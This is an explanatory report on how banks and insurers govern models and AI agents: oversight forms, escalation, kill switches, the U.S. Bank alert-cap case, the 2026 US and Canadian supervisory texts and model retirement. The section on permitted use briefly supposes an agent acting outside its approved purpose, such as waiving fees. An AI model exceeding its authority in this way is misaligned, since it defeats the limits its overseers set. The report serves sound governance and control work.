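# Human oversight, escalation and the retirement of AI models in banks, insurers and hospitals

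## How an institution hands a decision to a model

Banks often start from a model's output when they assess loan applications, as do insurers when they price policies and hospitals when they rank patients by urgency. A model is a quantitative or AI method that turns input data into an estimate, score, text or action. Sometimes an employee reads the output and decides, and sometimes the output takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Most arrangements fall somewhere between, and the institution has to choose one for each use case, which is one model applied to one business purpose. A credit score that helps set card limits and also determines which late payers get a phone call therefore has two use cases.

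The institution sets the model's decision authority: what the system may do without a person's approval, up to what amount, for which customers, and with which data and tools. It also needs a way for staff to report a bad output to someone who can stop it, and a way to take the model out of service later without breaking whatever depends on it.

### Why the institution stays answerable

Banks, insurers and hospitals work under licences, and each licence holder remains responsible for the duties that come with its licence when it delegates a decision to software. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, states this principle in *Guideline E-23* (2025): "Institutions are accountable for their use of models."

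There is also a practical reason. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The developer cannot prevent that, because only the institution chooses which customers to score and what follows from a low score.

Buying a model from someone else does little to change an institution's responsibility for how it is used. From 2004 U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, ran Searchspace, a commercial program that scanned transactions for signs of money laundering. The program was older than the current generation of AI, but the bank's staff still had to decide how many of its warnings to look at, and they decided badly. In its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) imposed the penalty on the bank.

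### Statute, regulation and guidance

Institutions take instructions about models from statutes, regulations and supervisory guidance, which differ greatly in legal force. A statute, passed by a legislature, is binding. A regulation, or rule, that an agency makes under a statute is also binding. The agency generally has to publish a proposal and take public comments first, as the CFPB explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule* (2021). In supervisory guidance, a supervisor describes what it looks for and gives examples of practice it considers sound. In the United States, guidance creates no legal obligation.

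The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a regulation, bars the central bank's examiners from criticising a bank for "violating" guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. Banks and their trade associations supported the rule. Two public interest groups opposed it, and one objection was that banks would feel freer to ignore guidance altogether.

The 2026 model guidance also states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for non-compliance. In a footnote, however, the Federal Reserve keeps its power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that ignores the guidance may therefore still face action over the consequences.

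In 2008 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), U.S. Bank's supervisor, told the bank's management that it had not validated its Searchspace system in line with an OCC bulletin. Validation is a check, by people who did not build the model, that it is sound and fit for its stated use. In 2010 the OCC found that someone had since validated the system, but that his main job was looking after it. Although the bulletin was guidance, FinCEN later listed the lack of independent validation among the ways the bank's anti-money-laundering programme fell short of a statute, the Bank Secrecy Act.

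### Three lines of defence

An institution needs to name who inside it is responsible. Financial firms usually divide responsibility among three lines of defence. Under international guidelines published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks should apply this scheme to operational risk.

The business unit is the first line. At a lender, this is the lending department, which owns the scoring model, profits from it and is responsible for its daily behaviour. The second line is an independent risk function, which challenges the department's assessment, usually carries out or commissions the validation, and monitors model risk across the firm. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors examine whether the other two lines are doing their work properly, generally without repeating the validation, and report to the board.

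The separation exists because the lending manager wants loans to go out. Some industries let the first two lines blend, but financial regulators require a clear boundary between them, according to *Explained*, the Chartered IIA's introduction to the scheme for internal auditors. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people who have the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to be objective about it, and enough standing in the organisation to get it fixed. A junior validator can have the expertise and independence but lacks the standing if nobody has to answer their reports.

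### The inventory, the ranking and the life of a model

None of the three lines can monitor a model it does not know exists, so the institution keeps an inventory. For every model the institution identifies, OSFI expects the inventory to record at least an identifier, a description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer and the origin (in-house or bought). If the risk is more than negligible, OSFI also expects it to record the model's version, who reviewed and approved it, its data sources, its approved uses and known limitations, the other models or systems it depends on, and the date of the next review. Some large banks use dedicated software for the inventory, while others with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets.

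An institution with hundreds of entries cannot examine them all equally closely, so it ranks them by materiality and risk. Materiality is how much the use case matters to the business. The Federal Reserve derives it from the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Risk is how much harm the use case could do. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, shows how the two can differ with the example of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps using the tools it has. An agent that does a trivial job may still have access to a large amount of sensitive data, and a ranking by business importance alone would put it near the bottom.

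The rating then applies at each stage of the model's life. Someone proposes the model and states its purpose. Developers build or buy it. Validators test it, and an approver, often a committee, accepts it for particular uses, perhaps with conditions. Once it is in use, the owner monitors it, and the institution periodically checks whether it still suits its purpose. Finally, the institution retires it. The stages need not happen in this order, since a change in the data or a new use can send a working model back to validation.

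### Forms of human oversight

An institution that approves a model still has to decide what people will do while the model is running. The Financial Stability Board defines several forms of oversight, which differ mainly in when a person gets involved.

With a human-in-the-loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The Board's example is the approval of a health insurance claim. With a human-on-the-loop, the system acts alone while a person monitors it and can step in, as when a chatbot handles routine enquiries and alerts an employee to a frustrated customer. A human-in-command is less directly involved, and decides how much autonomy the system has and what its limits are. This arrangement is meant mainly for AI agents. A kill switch stops a system immediately or restricts what it can do. It may shut off a trading algorithm completely or gradually hand the work back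 to people. Customer appeal, which the Board calls "contestability", lets a customer ask a person to review a decision after it is made, such as a refused loan.

Real systems mix these forms, so the labels can mislead. A lender may truthfully say its loan process has a human in the loop when people see only one application in seven. For the other six, the human is on the loop at best. A person's presence also proves little by itself. The Financial Stability Board counts oversight as meaningful only if the people doing it have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. They also need time, which the Board's phrase leaves out and which may be the scarcest of these.

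### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the probability that each applicant will default. The system approves applications with a probability below 4%, declines those above 12%, and sends the rest to staff. The lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and 15% of them go to staff. Staff spend 20 minutes on each, so the 1,500 cases take 500 hours. If one employee can spend about 125 hours a month on this work, the lender needs four employees to do it.

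Now the referred share rises to 40%. The lender may have widened the band out of caution after some bad loans. Or nobody has touched the thresholds at all, and a weakening economy has pushed more applicants into the middle. Either way there are 4,000 cases and the same four people. With *N* applications, a referred share *s* and *H* staff hours, the minutes available for each case are

*m* = 60*H* / (*N* × *s*)

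which here gives 30,000 / 4,000, or 7.5 minutes.

| Share referred | Cases a month | Minutes per case with 500 staff hours | Staff hours needed for 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500 | 20 | 500 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 12 | 833 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 7.5 | 1,333 |

On paper the lender has more human oversight than before, since people now see 40% of applications. But in seven and a half minutes a reviewer can do little more than read the form and the score, with no time to check a bank statement or ring an employer. It is easiest to accept the score, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes reviewers more likely to do so.

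The lender could instead keep the 20 minutes per case by employing nearly eleven reviewers rather than four, let the queue grow by 2,500 cases a month, or narrow the band again, so that the system decides applications the lender had thought too uncertain for it. Setting the boundary is therefore as much a staffing decision as a technical one, and if nobody makes it openly, whoever controls the department's headcount makes it by default.

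U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts that its monitoring software could raise and based the caps on its number of investigators rather than on the riskiness of the transactions, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018). In 2012, the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

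The bank had a good way to measure what it was missing because of the caps. Investigators took a sample of transactions that fell just outside the limits and reviewed them as if the software had flagged them. They regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions to the authorities, and in some tests as many as 80%. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing but kept the caps.

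A later review covering six months produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports of suspicious activity, or about nine reports per hundred alerts. The tests had a much higher yield, but they looked only at transactions close to the limit, so their percentages should not be applied to everything the bank ignored. The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and FinCEN imposed a further penalty.

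The invented lender could run the same kind of test cheaply. Each month it would send staff a random sample of applications from just outside the band, without showing them the model's results, and count how often their decisions differed from the model's.

### Escalating a case and escalating a fault

Escalation means passing something to a person with more authority when a stated trigger occurs, and within a stated time. The word is used for two different tasks.

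Suppose a reviewer at the lender opens an application from a self-employed plumber and sees that the model has counted only half his income. The loan is above her limit, so she escalates the case to a senior underwriter, who has until the end of the next working day to decide. He approves it, which is an override because a person's decision has replaced the model's output. Escalating a case in this way corrects the decision for one applicant.

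By Friday she has seen eleven such applicants and helped each of them by overriding the model. She could not help the self-employed applicants whose halved incomes pushed them over the 12% line, because the system declined them automatically and they never reached her desk. Somebody has to escalate the fault in the model to someone other than the underwriter, who can approve loans but cannot change or restrict the software.

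A fault should be reported first to the model's owner, who can narrow the model's authority the same day, for instance by sending every self-employed applicant to staff (the table shows the effect on workload). The other users need to know because they may be relying on the same wrong figure. The validators also need to know, so they can find out why their tests missed the fault, as does the approver, who can withdraw permission to use the model. A serious fault also goes to senior management and the board. If the lender bought the model, it must tell the supplier too. Applicants who were wrongly refused are owed a new decision. Whether the lender must tell the supervisor depends on the applicable law.

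Relying on an observant reviewer to notice a problem is a poor way to trigger action. OSFI expects institutions to define breach thresholds in advance, along with contingency plans and escalation procedures for a model that deteriorates or fails. The lender might set one threshold for the share of outputs that staff override and another for the share of applications referred, since a jump in referrals from 15% to 40% is itself a warning.

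Both kinds of escalation, of individual cases and of faults in the system, failed at U.S. Bank. Branch employees referred individual money transfers to the compliance department as suspicious, but its anti-money-laundering staff did not investigate those referrals until June 2013. In December 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer in writing that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that more alerts needed attention. He wrote again in April 2010, but the bank kept its caps on alerts. In 2013, employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps and the risk of fines. FinCEN found that the chief compliance officer removed those references.

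Compliance normally belongs to the second line of defence, so this failure occurred in the function that is supposed to catch the first line's mistakes. Every warning went through one person who could stop it. A separate route to internal audit or directly to the board would at least have let someone else read the warnings.

### Replacing the model

Eventually the lender retires its model, perhaps because overrides have become too frequent or a better model is available. OSFI expects an institution to tell everyone affected, keep the old model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, identify any additional requirements for a supplier's model, and monitor downstream effects.

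For the lender, those effects start with the old score's other uses. If the collections team also uses it, switching it off leaves them with an empty field or, worse, a stale number that still looks current. The lender can check for such uses in the inventory's record of dependencies, provided someone has kept it up to date.

The thresholds also need to be reworked, because a new model may spread its estimates differently, so that 40% of applicants fall between the old limits of 4% and 12%, up from 15%. Running both models on the same applications for a month would show this before the extra cases reached the four reviewers. The lender also has to decide which model's score applies to cases already in the queue, and to keep enough of the old records to answer a customer who appeals in March against a refusal from January. It can keep the fallback copy in storage but should remove the copy's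 live connections to customer data and the payment system.

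## US bank supervision: from the 2011 model guidance to the 2026 examiner framework

For fifteen years, examiners judged how American banks handled their models mainly by the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text that excludes the newest kinds of AI, and in November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for those kinds of AI.

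### The 2011 guidance

The agencies built the guidance around effective challenge and specified what banks needed to achieve it. Validators should have explicit authority to dispute developers' choices and escalate their findings. A bank could show that validators had influence by pointing to models it had changed after validation. Complaints from a model's users also help, but they are one-sided because users seldom question results that suit them. A lending manager, for example, will object to a score that rejects good customers much sooner than to one that accepts bad ones.

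The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the staff who control model risk to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and the inventory to list the restrictions. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, except under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. Control staff could make a temporary exception to the usual validation procedures, but the exception needed its own controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation.

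The passage on overrides bears most directly on human oversight. Staff overrule almost every model at times, and the agencies treated overrides as a sign that the model was falling short in some respect. They expected banks to examine the reasons and track how the overridden cases turned out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, often meant that the model needed rebuilding.

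Suppose a lender's staff approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, each with an estimated 15% chance of default. If those estimates are right, about 30 of them will default. If only ten do, the staff are probably noticing something that the model doesn't account for. It is much harder to check cases where staff refuse applicants whom the model would have approved, since the lender never finds out whether those people would have repaid.

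Monitoring started when a model went live. The bank was to check that the incoming data stayed accurate and that nobody had changed the code without approval. The bank was also to compare the model's output with other models and with what later happened, and to review every model at least once a year. If outcomes kept falling outside the acceptable range, the bank was to redevelop the model.

The agencies said much less about retirement. Banks were to include "recently retired" models in their inventories as well as live ones. They were also to test a revised model alongside the original before switching, and to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The agencies did not describe how to take a model out of use, including whom to tell, which records to keep, or how to find the other systems that still relied on it.

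### The revision of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the replacement for the 2011 guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies kept effective challenge, validation and the comparison of a model's output with real outcomes, but they removed much of the detail. The text attached to the Federal Reserve's letter has no passage on overrides and sets no interval for reviews. It also drops the explicit authority of control staff to restrict a model and the contingency plan for vendor models. The inventory now covers models "under development or in use", which excludes retired models.

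A bank can still do all of these things. But in the example of the hypothetical lender, where a reviewer overrode the model for eleven self-employed applicants in one week, the 2011 guidance gave the bank a reason to have someone count the overrides. Under the 2026 guidance, the lender would have to decide to count them on its own initiative.

The agencies also narrowed the scope. Their 2011 guidance covered all banks but let smaller ones do less. They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller ones only if their models are unusually widespread or complex, or their business goes beyond traditional community banking. The agencies now define a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

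The guidance does not cover AI agents or generative AI, which produces text, images or code, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to choose controls through its existing risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's examiners' handbook on model risk and a 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, the kind of software whose alerts U.S. Bank had capped.

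In the same bulletin the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have issued it. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology. In that request, the FDIC mentions AI agents and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

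By October, examiners from the three agencies had nonetheless begun asking what limits banks place on AI systems, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system, according to a Reuters story in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC issued its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. "Super Intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, taken from a presidential order, and it covers ordinary systems as well as advanced ones. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person edited and approved it. The agency wrote it mainly for generative AI and agents, which the April guidance did not cover.

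Examiners get sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two of them.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
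| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

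All of them follow the principle that controls could be stronger where the possible consequences of a failure or misuse are worse. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to those consequences. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present greater risk than an advanced model that only helps employees write drafts. The drafting tool's mistakes reach an employee first, whereas a payment agent with one bad rule can send money to the wrong account, and the bank may not get it back. Under the April guidance, the agent would probably not count as a model because it only follows fixed rules.

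#### The four tiers

The OCC illustrates the principle with four risk tiers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, lists seven factors examiners may use to place a use case in a tier: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance (where the system came from). *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out the profiles and examples.

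| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of payments held for suspected fraud; market access |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human-on-the-loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers; handling of money-laundering alerts; coding help that changes internal code or access to data |
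| 3, moderate | Supports a decision, with a mandatory human-in-the-loop; limited sensitive data; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos; research with an agent's help |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools; general coding help; answers to employees' questions |

If the hypothetical lender used a generative system to process its applications, the automatic approvals and refusals would look like tier 1, and the cases that staff decide with the system's help would look like tier 2. Coding assistants appear in both tier 2 and tier 4 because a product that is harmless at one bank may be able to change live systems at another. The tiers are illustrative, and the OCC attaches no scoring formula or fixed set of controls to them.

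A person's role in a use case can lower its tier, so a bank has some incentive to overstate that role. Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions, because an examiner may ask for proof of the oversight that the lower rating depends on.

#### Permitted use

Before putting a system into use, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what the system is for, what it is not for, who or what may start it and which data it may access. Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), highlights the OCC's suggestion that banks state these boundaries in testable terms. The firm gives the example of a customer service agent that may answer account enquiries and book appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. An auditor can test the limit on fees by searching the agent's log for waivers,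 but could not test a description such as "helps customers with their accounts".

The bank may also set out in writing what the system can do alone and what calls for review, approval, abstention or escalation. The OCC contemplates an inventory that links this decision authority to the system's owner, provider, permissions and fallback arrangements.

An examiner may treat anything an agent does outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. If an agent exceeds its purpose by waiving a fee the bank would have waived anyway, the limit on its actions has still failed, and the agent may next waive a fee the bank wanted to keep.

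#### Human oversight

The OCC's definitions of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are close to the Financial Stability Board's. A reviewer may need expertise, information, authority and capacity, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The OCC warns that oversight may be undermined if reviewers have large volumes of approvals or if monitoring leaves too little time to step in. It also says a reviewer's part should not shrink to "a nominal click".

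The hypothetical lender's staff are moving in that direction, as their time per case has fallen from 20 minutes to seven and a half. There is no set threshold for minutes or approvals, so the examiner judges whether they have reached that point.

Human review can also become less effective when the AI system changes. A generative model may answer the same question differently each time, and its supplier may update it without the bank's involvement. Steptoe notes that a single validation may therefore be insufficient. Under the monitoring component, a bank may set thresholds for escalation according to how much harm the system could do and how fast it changes. Morrison Foerster adds in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that this monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. For example, an agent that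 handles 99.9% of payments correctly could still mishandle the largest payment of the year.

#### Resilience

An AI agent can take actions it should not while every technical indicator stays normal, so an ordinary outage alarm, which goes off when a system stops, would not detect the problem. For its more consequential systems, a bank may therefore document and test how it would detect and contain such behaviour, suspend the system, continue the work without it, recover, and remedy any harm to customers.

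The controls the OCC points to work at different moments. Narrow permissions keep an agent out of accounts it does not need. A rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given period, and a circuit breaker cuts it off automatically when something crosses a set threshold. If those fail, the bank can use the kill switch, but it then needs a fallback it has already tested. A bank that stops a payment agent at noon has to recover the wrong payments made that morning and find another way to make the rest of the day's payments, probably with fewer people than did the job before the bank introduced the agent.

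Customers increasingly have their own AI agents. A bank cannot switch these off, but it can identify them, limit what they may do through its channels and revoke their access.

### The dispute over non-binding guidance

The framework places no new requirements on banks and contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate risk appetite (a statement of how much risk the board will accept) for it. Mayer Brown describes the language as largely permissive, with many items that a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

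Examiners also have less power to require changes. A "matter requiring attention" is a formal finding that a bank's management has to correct. Since 2 November 2026, two days before the framework came out, OCC and FDIC examiners have been able to issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring point out that a departure from the framework does not by itself qualify.

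A lesser weakness becomes a "supervisory observation". The bank need not correct it or show it to the board, and examiners may not formally track the bank's response, according to Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision MRAs and Enforcement Framework* (2026). An examiner who found an unvalidated system like U.S. Bank's today would probably have to tie it to the Bank Secrecy Act or to a material financial risk before the bank had to act. FedScoop reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the agencies to rescind the policies that curb examiners' powers.

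Critics say the April revision leaves banks to guess what examiners expect. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a contributed article in American Banker, argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit generative AI, but that putting nothing in its place was dangerous. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges them. The older guidance assumed one model with a named owner, whereas agents often work in chains, so one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and it is unclear who is responsible for the result.

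The November framework partly meets this objection because banks can now read the questions, but they still have to guess which answers will be acceptable. The OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI, yet Morrison Foerster lists setting one among the things a board may do under the governance component. The National Law Review article suggests that banks consider whether their controls address the themes of the framework, although they are not required to use the framework itself.

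One argument for flexibility is that the agencies wrote the 2011 guidance for statistical models. Even the contributor to American Banker accepts that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April revision as room for responsible innovation. Another argument is that banks can mistake suggestions for orders. The agencies found that banks often read their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers as prescriptive, and that some applied heightened oversight to all suppliers whatever the risk, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. Heightened oversight of low-risk suppliers leaves staff less time to check high-risk ones.

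But those banks were reading guidance that was already non-binding, so the label alone does not stop them from treating it as an order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took a similar view of SR 11-7 in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019). The Federal Reserve maintained that the letter bound nobody. The GAO concluded that it was still a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act because it could lead banks to change how they operate. The Federal Reserve therefore had to submit the letter to Congress, though the opinion did not make the guidance enforceable.

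Supervisors can more easily justify leaving methods to banks than failing to state standards. No supervisor could sensibly set a single limit, for every bank, on how many approvals a reviewer may handle in an hour. But a supervisor could ask each bank to measure and justify its own number, much as the agencies once asked banks to analyse their overrides. Each bank could then choose its method and would know what it has to be able to show.

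### How little the texts ask about retirement

US supervisors ask very little of banks on model retirement, and they ask for less in the April guidance than they did in 2011. None of the OCC's sixteen components is devoted to retirement. The word appears once in Morrison Foerster's summary, at the end of a list of stages at which a bank may consider its legal obligations.

The resilience component helps with part of retiring a system, because a bank that has tested a fallback has something to switch to. But a suspended system normally returns to service with its connections and users still in place, so a suspension plan can leave out dependencies that a retirement plan has to address.

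At the hypothetical lender, the collections team was still using the old credit score when the lending department replaced it. Under the 2011 guidance, the score would have stayed in the inventory for a time as a recently retired model, and a validator or auditor might have noticed that collections still used it. Under the 2026 guidance, the lender can remove it from the inventory on the day the lending department stops using it. Canada's supervisor, by contrast, sets out steps for decommissioning a model.

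## Canada's guideline on the whole life of a model, with the UK's principles

OSFI published the final Guideline E-23 on 11 September 2025 and will apply it from 1 May 2027. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions. The new one extends to insurers and to every kind of model, from an old actuarial formula to generative AI, and according to OSFI's *Backgrounder* it does not rule out any modelling approach. Unlike the US agencies in April 2026, OSFI applies the same principles whatever the algorithm. No institution has yet had to meet the guideline, so there is no record of how well it works.

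### From the risk rating to the approver

An institution must first rate each model's risk. In its November 2023 consultation draft, OSFI named quantitative factors, such as the portfolio's size and growth and the possible effect on customers, and qualitative ones, such as the model's purpose, its complexity and the reliability of its data. A model for a small portfolio can therefore still get a high rating, and a poor validation can raise any model's rating.

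The rating helps determine how senior the approver must be, how closely the institution monitors the model and how often independent reviewers reassess it. OSFI does not prescribe a rating scale. A lender might let a department head approve a low-rated model and have validators review it every three years, but send a high-rated one to an executive committee and review it annually. A new model has no track record, so the draft suggested a cautious provisional rating. Growth in the business, worse performance or a material change to the model would prompt a new rating.

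Firms asked how far downstream they had to trace a model's risks, into the other models and processes that use its output. The draft had made downstream effects part of the rating. OSFI removed the explicit reference from the final principles and told institutions to decide what is reasonable given the model's rating, which is somewhat circular. A credit score for a small line of loans, for example, may look harmless and get a low rating. The lender then has a reason not to search for the other models that rely on the score, even though those models would have raised its rating. The lender can avoid this by listing a model's direct users before rating the model.

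### What the monitoring standards contain

OSFI expects an institution's monitoring standards to define breach thresholds and what counts as a material change to a model. Suppose the hypothetical lender has 20,000 borrowers, its model predicts that 5% of them will default within a year, and it treats a default rate of 6.5% as a breach. Across all borrowers, that rate means 1,300 defaults instead of 1,000, which would almost never happen by chance if borrowers default independently of one another. But in a group of 200 self-employed borrowers, it means 13 defaults instead of ten, and an accurate model would breach the threshold about one year in five. The lender needs a wider margin for small groups, or frequent false alarms will lead its staff to ignore breaches.

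The standards must also contain contingency plans, with escalation procedures, for a model that is unavailable, deteriorating or failing. If the lender's model is unavailable for an afternoon, applications can wait. If it is deteriorating, the lender may keep it and refer more cases to staff, if it has enough of them. If it fails, somebody has to decide that day whether to bring back an earlier model or stop lending, and the escalation procedure should already name that person. In the draft, OSFI also wanted institutions to notify downstream users of unsatisfactory results and follow up with a plan to fix the problem.

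### Models that act or re-tune themselves

The final guideline also calls for processes to handle autonomous decisions, "autonomous re-parametrization" and drift. Autonomous re-parametrization means that a model adjusts its own settings in response to new data while in use. Drift is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those it learned from.

Firms asked how they could approve each modification to a model that changes continuously. OSFI replied that each institution should set its own criteria for when such a model has changed materially. In the draft, it had also suggested cataloguing changes to the calibration and re-evaluating the model when those changes crossed a threshold.

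The choice of baseline affects whether the lender notices gradual change. Suppose its model re-tunes itself every month, and the lender counts a shift of one percentage point in the average estimate as material. If the average rises by 0.2 points a month, comparing each version with the previous month's never triggers a review, even though the average rises by 2.4 points in a year. The lender would catch the change in the fifth month if it compared each version with the last one a person approved.

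The guideline covers systems that take actions in less detail. *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin OSFI published in July, fills some of the gap with practices that institutions "can consider", including limits on autonomy, triggers for escalation, approval checkpoints before high-risk actions, and manual fallbacks. OSFI also suggests giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, mainly for security. This should also make retirement easier, because a bank can cut off one agent without locking out other software, and any credential it forgets to revoke soon expires.

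### Decommissioning a score that feeds two other models

OSFI's reasons for retiring a model include a severe failure, repeated breaches of its thresholds, excessive overrides, a change in business or regulation, and obsolete data or methods. OSFI also lists four things the retirement process should include.

Suppose the lender's 20,000 borrowers owe $10,000 each, or $200 million in all. Its credit score estimates the probability that a borrower will fall 90 days behind on payments within a year, and the average is 5%. When that happens the lender loses 40% of the loan. A provisioning model reads the score to work out how much money to set aside for the coming year's losses:

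$200 million × 5% × 40% = $4 million

A pricing model takes the same score as input and adds the expected loss to the interest rate. For the average borrower, the increase is 5% × 40%, or 2 percentage points.

The lending department now wants earlier warning of trouble. It replaces the score with one that estimates the probability of falling only 30 days behind. The new score averages 9%, and the department writes it into the same database field.

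#### Notice to those affected

The draft made the model's owner responsible for alerting those affected before the retirement, and specifically mentioned the owners and users of downstream models.

If the lending department skips this step, the provisioning model treats 9% as the old kind of default and sets aside $7.2 million, $3.2 million too much. The pricing model adds 3.6 percentage points instead of 2, so the average borrower on a new $10,000 loan overpays by about $160 a year. Nothing crashes, and 9% is believable, so an automatic check for missing or absurd values would pass it. With notice, the owners of the two models could have converted the new figure or kept using the old score until they had rebuilt their own models.

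The examples of model stakeholders in OSFI's draft were all inside the institution. They did not include overcharged borrowers, so the lender's own plan would have to cover finding and refunding them.

#### Keeping the old model and its records

OSFI lets each institution decide how long to keep a retired model and its documentation. The institution can use them as a fallback if the replacement fails and, less obviously, as a benchmark.

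Suppose the lender did give notice and the provisioning team converted the new score properly. Six months later the provision has risen from $4 million to $5 million, although total lending has not changed. The finance director wants to know whether borrowers have become riskier or the new model rates the same borrowers as riskier. Staff run the old model on today's borrowers and get a provision of $4.3 million, so about $0.3 million of the increase comes from the borrowers and $0.7 million from the change of model. The lender could not separate the two if it had deleted the old model or stopped collecting one of its inputs.

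But the retained copy should not be able to act on live business. The trading firm Knight Capital left old code on its servers, with disastrous results.

#### Models bought from a supplier

OSFI asks institutions to work out what else they need to do when a model belongs to a third party. If the lender rents its scoring model, the supplier may hold the only working copy, and the lender cannot keep a fallback unless its contract provides for one. It can at least store past scores with their inputs, which would let it answer a customer's complaint but not score anyone new.

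Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025), a law firm's summary, recommends contract terms on documentation and contingency plans, and notes that some longer, riskier agreements may need amending. The lender has to negotiate those terms while the supplier still wants its business. These terms matter even more if the supplier, rather than the lender, withdraws the model.

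#### Monitoring downstream effects

After the switch, the institution should monitor whatever used the old model to make sure no effects remain. This step is the most likely to look unnecessary, because a lender can do everything else correctly and pass a sensible check on the day of the switch.

If the two downstream teams multiply the new score by 5/9, the average returns to 5% and the provision to $4 million, but the converted score can still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose half the borrowers are salaried and half are seasonal workers, and both groups have a 9% chance of falling 30 days behind. Seasonal workers usually catch up, and only 3% of all seasonal workers fall 90 days behind. Salaried borrowers who miss a payment have often lost their jobs, and 7% of all salaried borrowers fall 90 days behind. The old score could distinguish the two groups, but the converted score is 5%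 for both.

| | Chance of falling 90 days behind | Converted score | Points the pricing model should add | Points it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 3% | 5% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Salaried borrowers | 7% | 5% | 2.8 | 2.0 |

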